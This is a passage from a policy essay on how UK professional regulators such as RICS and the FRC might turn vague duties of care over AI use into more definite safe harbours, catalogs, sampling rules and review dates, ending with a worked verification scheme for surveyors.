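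Rathi of the Financial Conduct Authority estimated that AI changes every three to six months. At that pace, AI would go through nine to 17 generations in the time the tug case took, and 28 to 55 in the time *Bolitho* took. Even the legal statement, which was written because so few cases have reached the courts, took 19 months from the creation of its drafting group to publication.

Courts adapt quickly to errors they can see. Judges punished lawyers for fabricated citations within months, because the false document was already in front of them. Courts take longer to adapt when errors surface years later in someone's health or finances.

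Delay harms compensation less than guidance, because a court can still judge old conduct by the tools that existed at the time. This is harder than it sounds. Hand wrote in 1932 that a tug's owner could "now" get a suitable radio at small cost, although the voyage had taken place four years earlier. If that was a mistake, a similar one would matter more with AI, which changes much faster than radios did.

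The evidence may also no longer exist. Berz notes that the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, and many claims start later than that. English courts can partly remedy this. In a 2010 case, the court judged an injured worker's evidence generously because the employer had failed to take the noise measurements that the law required. Courts might treat a hospital the same way if it failed to keep an AI system's outputs when it should have.

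Lawyers still cite the tug case because its reasoning about lagging industries applies to any device. But a solicitor deciding this week whether to rely on a particular AI model can't find the answer in that case, and a court would probably not rule on that model until after the solicitor had stopped using it.

### When doubt becomes dangerous

Doubt about what a duty requires is often harmless, because a careful professional makes a sensible guess, and if the guess is wrong, someone notices and corrects it. Four features make this less likely.

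First, there is no **settled practice** for what to do when a professional and a model disagree. A solicitor with 60,000 documents to review can ask any colleague who handles large cases which software to use. A solicitor whose client has been offered £220,000 to settle a £500,000 claim may have no such guidance. The solicitor might think the client has a 60% chance of winning, which makes the claim worth £300,000, while a model with a good record puts the chance at 35%, which makes it worth £175,000. No established practice settles which figure should decide the advice. This uncertainty is tolerable because the solicitor can give the client both figures and explain the difference. The lack of a settled practice does most harm when the professional has to choose alone.

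Late discovery is worse because mistakes accumulate in the meantime. Mills & Reeve describe DERM, an AI system that assesses patients for skin cancer. If it finds nothing to worry about, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with limited human input and later gets written advice from a health professional. If a hospital discharges 100 patients a week this way and a missed cancer takes a year to come to light, 5,200 patients will have gone home under the same settings by then. Mills & Reeve point out that human assessors miss cancers too. As a safeguard, a professional also reviews patients from groups that DERM is known to assess less well. But a vague duty to monitor "appropriately" lets a hospital wait for missed cancers to come to light. A fixed requirement to have specialists re-examine a random sample each month would reveal some of them sooner.

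Some harm cannot be undone. If an agent overcharges a client, the firm can refund the money. But if the agent sends court papers containing a client's new address to a violent former partner, no judgment can make the address secret again, even if practice was settled and a court would find the firm's safeguards unreasonable. A rule requiring a person to approve any document containing a protected address would delay a few messages by some minutes, which is worthwhile even if the agent almost never makes this mistake.

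Finally, the professional may **gain from the lenient reading** of a duty. Suppose a solicitor charges £200 an hour to review 60 leases. The work takes 120 hours by hand or 15 with AI, so the client pays £24,000 or £3,000. The State Bar of Michigan has suggested that failing to use AI that greatly reduces costs could arguably make a fee unreasonable, but a solicitor who dislikes that conclusion can sincerely cite the risk of errors. At a fixed fee, the incentive reverses. Every hour of checking reduces the firm's profit, and the same solicitor may find the AI reliable enough. The duty of competence is identical in both cases, so a regulator that wants to predict how professionals will interpret it should find out how the work is paid for.

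An auditor might use AI to score every payment a company makes and investigate only the highest scores. There is little settled practice on where to set the threshold, and a higher one saves the auditor money if the fee is fixed. A fraud below the threshold may stay hidden until the company collapses and investors can't recover their losses. These problems reinforce one another, and "reasonable care" guides the auditor least in a case like this because a badly chosen threshold is unlikely to be corrected until it is too late.

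## What can regulators use between a principle and a rule?

An auditor who has to set a threshold for suspicious payments needs more guidance than the words "reasonable care", but a regulator that set one threshold for every company would often get it wrong. Regulators have several ways to make a duty more definite without deciding everything in advance. Surveyors, who value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs, already work under one of the more detailed attempts to do this.

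### A mandatory standard for surveyors

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) is a standard that binds members and regulated firms of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) worldwide. It took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies only to AI output that has a "material impact" on the service.

Firms must keep a written register of the systems that produce such output, giving each system's purpose and next review date. They must also keep a register of AI risks and update it at least quarterly. Before buying a system, they must send the supplier written questions on matters including its training data, its compliance with data law and its liability. They must tell clients in writing, before using AI, when and why they will use it. A surveyor must record whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose, and a named, qualified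 surveyor must accept responsibility for it. Firms that produce output in high volume can check random samples instead of writing a decision about each item.

These are mostly rules about records, and a disciplinary panel could check in minutes whether a register exists. The standard leaves harder questions to judgment, such as whether the output was reliable, how large a sample should be, and how many reports count as a high volume. Firms must record how far they tested a system in practice, but the standard sets no minimum, so an honest record of no testing would seem to comply. If a supplier refuses to answer, the firm can list the missing information as a risk and go ahead. A firm could therefore complete the paperwork and still use a bad tool, but its records would make it hard to claim that it had never considered the risks.

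Applying the phrase "material impact" also takes judgment. The standard's examples include a summary of documents that the surveyor relies on in a report, and a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate. Correcting a report's spelling presumably doesn't count. But if software sorts 200 photographs of a house and the surveyor looks carefully only at the ones near the top, the sorting is fairly close to a recommendation about where to investigate, and some surveyors would probably not notice.

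RICS's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains some of these choices. Its expert working group accepted the "need for vague phrasing to allow regulatory flexibility" and did not want a prescriptive definition of material impact. Consultation respondents objected to documenting uses without a material impact, and RICS agreed that firms need to record only uses that have one. This spares small firms some work, but a surveyor who wrongly decides that a use is immaterial leaves no record for an inspector to question.

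Some respondents wanted the requirements to vary with the risk of each tool. The group rejected this as "too subjective" for effective regulation and pointed out that the standard applies only to AI with a material impact, which the group considered high-risk anyway. But deciding what is material is also subjective, so the group has only moved that judgment to an earlier stage. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought the expectations were achievable, and many comments concerned the burden of documentation on small firms.

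### Guidance for auditors

Three weeks after the surveyors' standard took effect, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on generative AI and agents. The guidance is non-binding and leaves auditors as accountable as before. FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first from any audit regulator and presents it as good practice, not a response to poor audits.

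The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is mainly for the technical teams at audit firms, and much of it explains what can go wrong when a firm uses an AI tool. The output may be wrong or incomplete. Auditors may misuse sound output, for example by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them. The firm's method may also fall short of auditing standards even though the tool works.

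A firm can reduce the risk of bad output through design, testing, training and human review, and it can do less of one if it does more of another. If a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. A firm may even accept a tool that makes more mistakes than usual if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch false accounts. A rule that required auditors to check every output would take away that choice.

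In one of the FRC's examples, a hypothetical firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes. The tool divides the minutes into passages with fixed labels. The model then summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the period, and combines the results, citing a labelled passage for every point. This makes an invented point less likely and easier to catch. But the FRC describes its examples as "one way" to design a tool, and perhaps not the best, so a firm may get a good idea from copying one but has no promise of protection. *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, advises auditors to start with the examples because the FRC's guidance takes time to digest.

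| Question | Surveyors' standard | Auditors' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How much output must someone check? | Each item, or random samples at high volume; no sample size | It depends on testing, training and how the auditor will use the output |
| What if the supplier withholds information? | Record the gap as a risk | Consider more testing |
| When should the firm reassess a tool? | On a date the firm sets; AI risks at least quarterly | After a significant update, a new use, a problem, a change in standards or enough time |
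| What if the firm does something else? | It breaches a mandatory requirement | It must still meet auditing standards |

So a surveyor knows what to write down and what to tell the client, while an auditor learns more about where a summary is likely to go wrong. Neither learns how many outputs to check. McArdle and Benz (2026), in *AI accountability in professional services*, place RICS among the more prescriptive British professional bodies and note that the Solicitors Regulation Authority still emphasises existing duties. They also expect insurers to care about records, because firms that can show how they supervise AI may be easier to insure. Firms could then find guidance hard to ignore even though no regulator enforces it.

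### Ways to make a duty more definite

A **safe harbour** is a stated way of acting that counts as compliance but isn't the only way to comply. The surveyors' standard contains a small one. Firms must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for a task, but they can do this through a periodically reviewed policy instead of a new assessment for every job.

Safe harbours help small firms most, because these firms can follow the stated method without paying for advice. The regulator has to do nearly as much research as it would for a rule, but its mistakes do less harm, since a firm with a better method can use that instead. The main danger is that firms stop looking for better methods once they are protected. If the approved method misses half of the serious errors, firms that follow it will miss them too, and the regulator will have promised not to object. That promise may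 also not bind the courts. British banks had a similar problem with payment protection insurance, when following detailed rules did not protect them from the ombudsman.

A **code with evidential weight** gives less protection. A court or panel takes the code into account when deciding whether somebody acted properly, but departing from it is not automatically a breach of duty. RICS takes its professional standards into account in disciplinary cases and thinks judges are likely to do the same. Such a code can help where a profession has no settled practice for experts to describe. But nobody knows in advance how much weight it will carry, so cautious firms may treat every sentence as binding.

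Under **comply or explain**, a firm follows a recommendation or gives its reasons for doing something else. RICS takes a similar approach to provisions that use the word "should", recognising that an alternative may achieve the same or a better outcome. Nearly all the requirements in its AI standard use "must", so there is little room for alternatives there. Comply or explain works well for firms with enough expertise to justify another method, but the regulator has to read the explanations. If 1,000 firms each send one and each takes half an hour to assess, the regulator needs 500 hours. If it doesn't read them, firms will learn that a stock phrase about proportionality is enough.

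Regulators can also attach examples to a general category, a form Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) call a **catalog**. *Catalogs* describes a law against leaving an "unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. A judge can't excuse someone who left a dog, however good the reason, so the ban on leaving dogs and cats works like a rule. For other animals, the judge asks whether people ordinarily keep them as household pets. A hamster may qualify but an alligator does not, even if protecting alligators would prevent more cruelty. Each decision adds to the list, so the law becomes clearer with use without the legislature having to think of every animal.

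A catalog for AI agents might forbid them to file a court document, accept a settlement, sign a contract "or take any similar step" without a person's approval. It isn't obvious whether sending an email that reveals the client's secret address is a similar step. It is if the listed steps belong together because they are hard to undo, but not if they belong together because they commit the client to something. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that the items on a list can share more than one feature, and expect judges to choose between the features based on the law's context and purpose. A regulator could prevent the dispute by stating in the text which feature matters.

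A professional who doesn't want to wait for a court can ask the regulator for an **advisory opinion** on a planned use of AI. Tax authorities already give similar advance rulings. *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, by the law professors Casey and Niblett, cites research by Yehonatan Givati on how these rulings promote certainty, though Givati calls them an "unfulfilled promise" in the subtitle. An opinion on an AI system can be out of date when it arrives. If it takes four months and the supplier updates the system every month, it will describe a version that is four updates old. It makes more sense to ask about a practice, such as letting a system read client files under stated security terms. Some firms will still not ask, because the question draws attention to their doubts.

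In a **supervised trial**, firms use a new system under limits while the regulator watches, as in Utah's prescription-renewal pilots. The FRC has announced an Audit Tech and AI Sandbox for testing real uses with its input, according to RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI*. The FRC's guidance also describes trials within a firm, in which a few teams use a tool before it is fully certified, often alongside the ordinary procedure. Teams that run both can compare them while the ordinary procedure still protects the audit, but they do much of the work twice. Firms that volunteer for a regulator's trial are likely to have better staff and systems than other firms, so the results may be too optimistic.

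A rule can have an **expiry date**, after which it lapses unless renewed, or a **review date**, by which the regulator must reconsider it. A review date is easier to satisfy on paper, because the regulator can say it looked and found nothing to change. An expiry date forces a decision, but a useful rule may lapse because the legislature was busy, and firms may not invest in complying with a rule that could soon be gone.

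Scheduled reviews are uncommon in the AI rules for professions. California's legislature ordered a review of the AI standard for judges but not of its new provisions on lawyers. RICS plans to review its standard regularly (Ward, 2026, *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies*), but the standard sets no date for this, although it makes firms review their AI risks every quarter. Regulators could also tie reviews to events. The audit guidance suggests that firms recertify a tool when an update materially changes its performance or when problems appear, and a regulator could reopen a rule for the same reasons.

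### Principles first, rules later

Regulators can use these forms in sequence. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that policymakers regulating companies that develop the most advanced AI start mainly with high-level principles, although some requirements could be rules from the beginning. They also recommend that regulators and outside parties closely monitor how the companies comply, and that regulators urgently build their own capacity. The requirements should then probably become more specific over time.

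The recommendation depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and information but can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They say more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

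Several of them hold for the professions. Regulators of lawyers and doctors also know less about AI than they would like, and nobody has much experience of supervising AI agents. But some risks are already well understood, and regulators don't need to wait for practice to mature before they prohibit invented citations.

The assumption about coping with uncertainty fits large audit firms but not sole practitioners, who can't employ a team to work out what a principle means. Close oversight is also much harder when there are many small firms. A regulator with 50 inspectors could assign five full-time to each of ten AI developers. If those inspectors each worked 200 days a year and had to cover 10,000 law firms, each firm would get one day of inspection a year. The sequence therefore suits large firms better than small ones, which need something like a safe harbour from the start.

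The lawyer Breedon thinks principles work best where practitioners share a clear sense of good conduct, but Schuett and colleagues would rely on principles most at the beginning, when that shared sense is weakest. They can both be right if supervisors make up for this weakness by telling firms what they got wrong while the mistakes are still small. Without that supervision, professionals have only a vague duty to guide them.

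British regulators have not settled on one order since 2024. RICS went straight to mandatory requirements, even though its standard acknowledges that members' knowledge of AI is uneven. The FRC came closer to the sequence, describing its guidance as a foundation for future work. The Financial Conduct Authority has published examples of good and poor practice but declined to write AI rules. In 2026, Breedon argued for a mix of high-level principles and a few non-negotiable rules, without treating the principles as a temporary stage.

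*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) challenges the move towards specific rules more directly. It argues that long-standing law on injury, contract and crime can govern new technology, and that new laws written in a hurry may be less durable and less general. This argument counts against rules tied to particular products, but much less against lasting ones such as a duty to keep records.

### An instruction for each case

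Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argued that technology could remove the need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and software would turn it into a specific command for each person's situation, which they call a **microdirective**. In their comparison, a yield sign is a standard, a stop sign is a crude rule, and an early microdirective is a traffic light that adjusts to the traffic, weather and time of day but shows the driver only red or green.

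A similar program could select which citations a lawyer should check. Suppose each check costs £5 and always catches a false citation, and an undetected false citation does £2,000 of harm. A check is then worth the money when the chance that the citation is false is above 0.25%. If the program estimates that chance at 3% for two of the 20 citations in a brief, 0.5% for six and 0.1% for the other 12, it selects the first eight.

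However, somebody has to choose the £2,000 figure. At £500 the lawyer would check two citations, and at £10,000 all 20. A supplier that sells the program to busy lawyers might prefer the lowest figure, while judges would probably choose the highest. Casey and Niblett accept that lawmakers would have to settle such questions precisely and in advance, since a program designed only to minimise car accidents, for instance, would set the speed limit at zero.

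Lawmakers who can't agree on an aim could have the program predict what judges would decide, based on past cases. Casey and Niblett point out that the program would copy any bias judges share and would need many past decisions. If it replaced judges, there would be few or no new cases, so the law would stop developing. They also ask what should happen if the program predicts that 60% of judges would find someone liable. The person could pay all of the damages or 60% of them, and either would change the law. Most professional uses of AI lack the past decisions that such a program would need.

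Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, raised a deeper objection to a similar proposal by Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat. Lawmakers work out their goals partly by considering how to achieve them, Klass argued, so they can't fix every goal and its weight at the start and leave the rest to programmers. Klass also argued that giving people individual commands without reasons threatens the rule of law and makes abuses in lawmaking harder to detect. If two lawyers with similar briefs had to check different numbers of citations, neither could tell whether the difference was justified. Eidenmueller (2021), in *Why Personalized Law?*, thought that governments should focus instead on controlling how powerful companies personalise their treatment of people.

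It is also unclear who would be accountable for a mistake and have to compensate the client. If a lawyer follows the program's instruction not to check a citation and it turns out to be false, the lawyer has obeyed the law, the supplier has used the required figure, and the legislature can say that it accepted a small risk.

Better prediction may instead be a reason to keep standards. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that as computers get better at finding and predicting law, the uncertainty of standards becomes less of a disadvantage. On this view, a lawyer could use a program to predict how a court would see a planned check, and a judge could still disagree with the prediction. That seems a safer use of the technology, because a wrong prediction would not become the law.

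### One duty in four parts

A regulator can combine several of these forms. Suppose a professional body wants surveying firms to verify AI output and adopts the following provisions.

| Part | Wording | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Take reasonable steps to verify AI output used in professional work | Permanent |
| Safe harbour | A firm has taken reasonable steps if a qualified person compares 60 randomly chosen outputs a month with their sources (or all of them, if there are fewer), and checks all the rest after finding a serious error | 18 months, unless renewed |
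| Prohibition | Nobody may record that a person verified an output unless that person compared it with its sources | Permanent |
| Review date | The body publishes the combined results of firms' checks and decides whether to renew or change the safe harbour | Every 15 months |

A firm might use AI to draft 400 property reports a month. If each comparison takes ten minutes, checking every report would take about 67 hours, while checking the sample of 60 would take ten. If 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. The firm would then have to check the other 340 almost every month, which would be a good reason to find a better system. A sole practitioner with ten reports a month would check all ten.

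The safe harbour is less reliable when errors are rarer. If 1% of the drafts are seriously wrong, the sample misses all four faulty drafts in about half of the months, so an average of about two faulty reports a month reach clients. That may be tolerable for a misstated service charge but not for a missed structural defect. The body could exclude reports on structural safety from the safe harbour, and the general duty would then require more of the firm. A firm could also replace the sample with a better test of its system, but it would have to convince the body that its method was reasonable.

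The prohibition is aimed at approvals given without checking. A firm that gives one employee 300 drafts to approve in a day can no longer record them as verified by a person unless the employee compares each one with its sources. The prohibition doesn't depend on people checking better than machines, so it should remain useful as AI improves. A firm that trusts a checking program can use it and state that the program did the checking.

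A single ban is also easier to enforce than ten. Almendares and Gilbert (2021) argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that when a state doesn't enforce a rule, it gives people a fairly clear sign that it can't, and some will take advantage. Failure to enforce a standard is harder to interpret, so people may continue to comply. The body should therefore ban only what its inspectors can investigate. Here they could check how quickly an employee approved a batch of drafts, and watch the employee compare a few.

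The review would also give the body information that no single firm has. If 200 firms each check 60 outputs a month, they make 144,000 comparisons a year. An error that occurs once in 2,000 outputs would appear about 72 times in the combined results, while a single firm would have only a 30% chance of seeing it in a year. Firms will report such errors honestly only if the body promises not to discipline them just because their samples revealed a mistake.

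The body might learn from these results that a checking program now finds more errors than surveyors do. It could then replace the monthly comparison with regular tests of the program on reports with known errors, without changing the duty or the prohibition. If the body misses the deadline, the safe harbour lapses three months later and firms have only the general duty to guide them. Large firms would probably keep using their own methods, but a sole practitioner would again have to guess what "reasonable steps" means.
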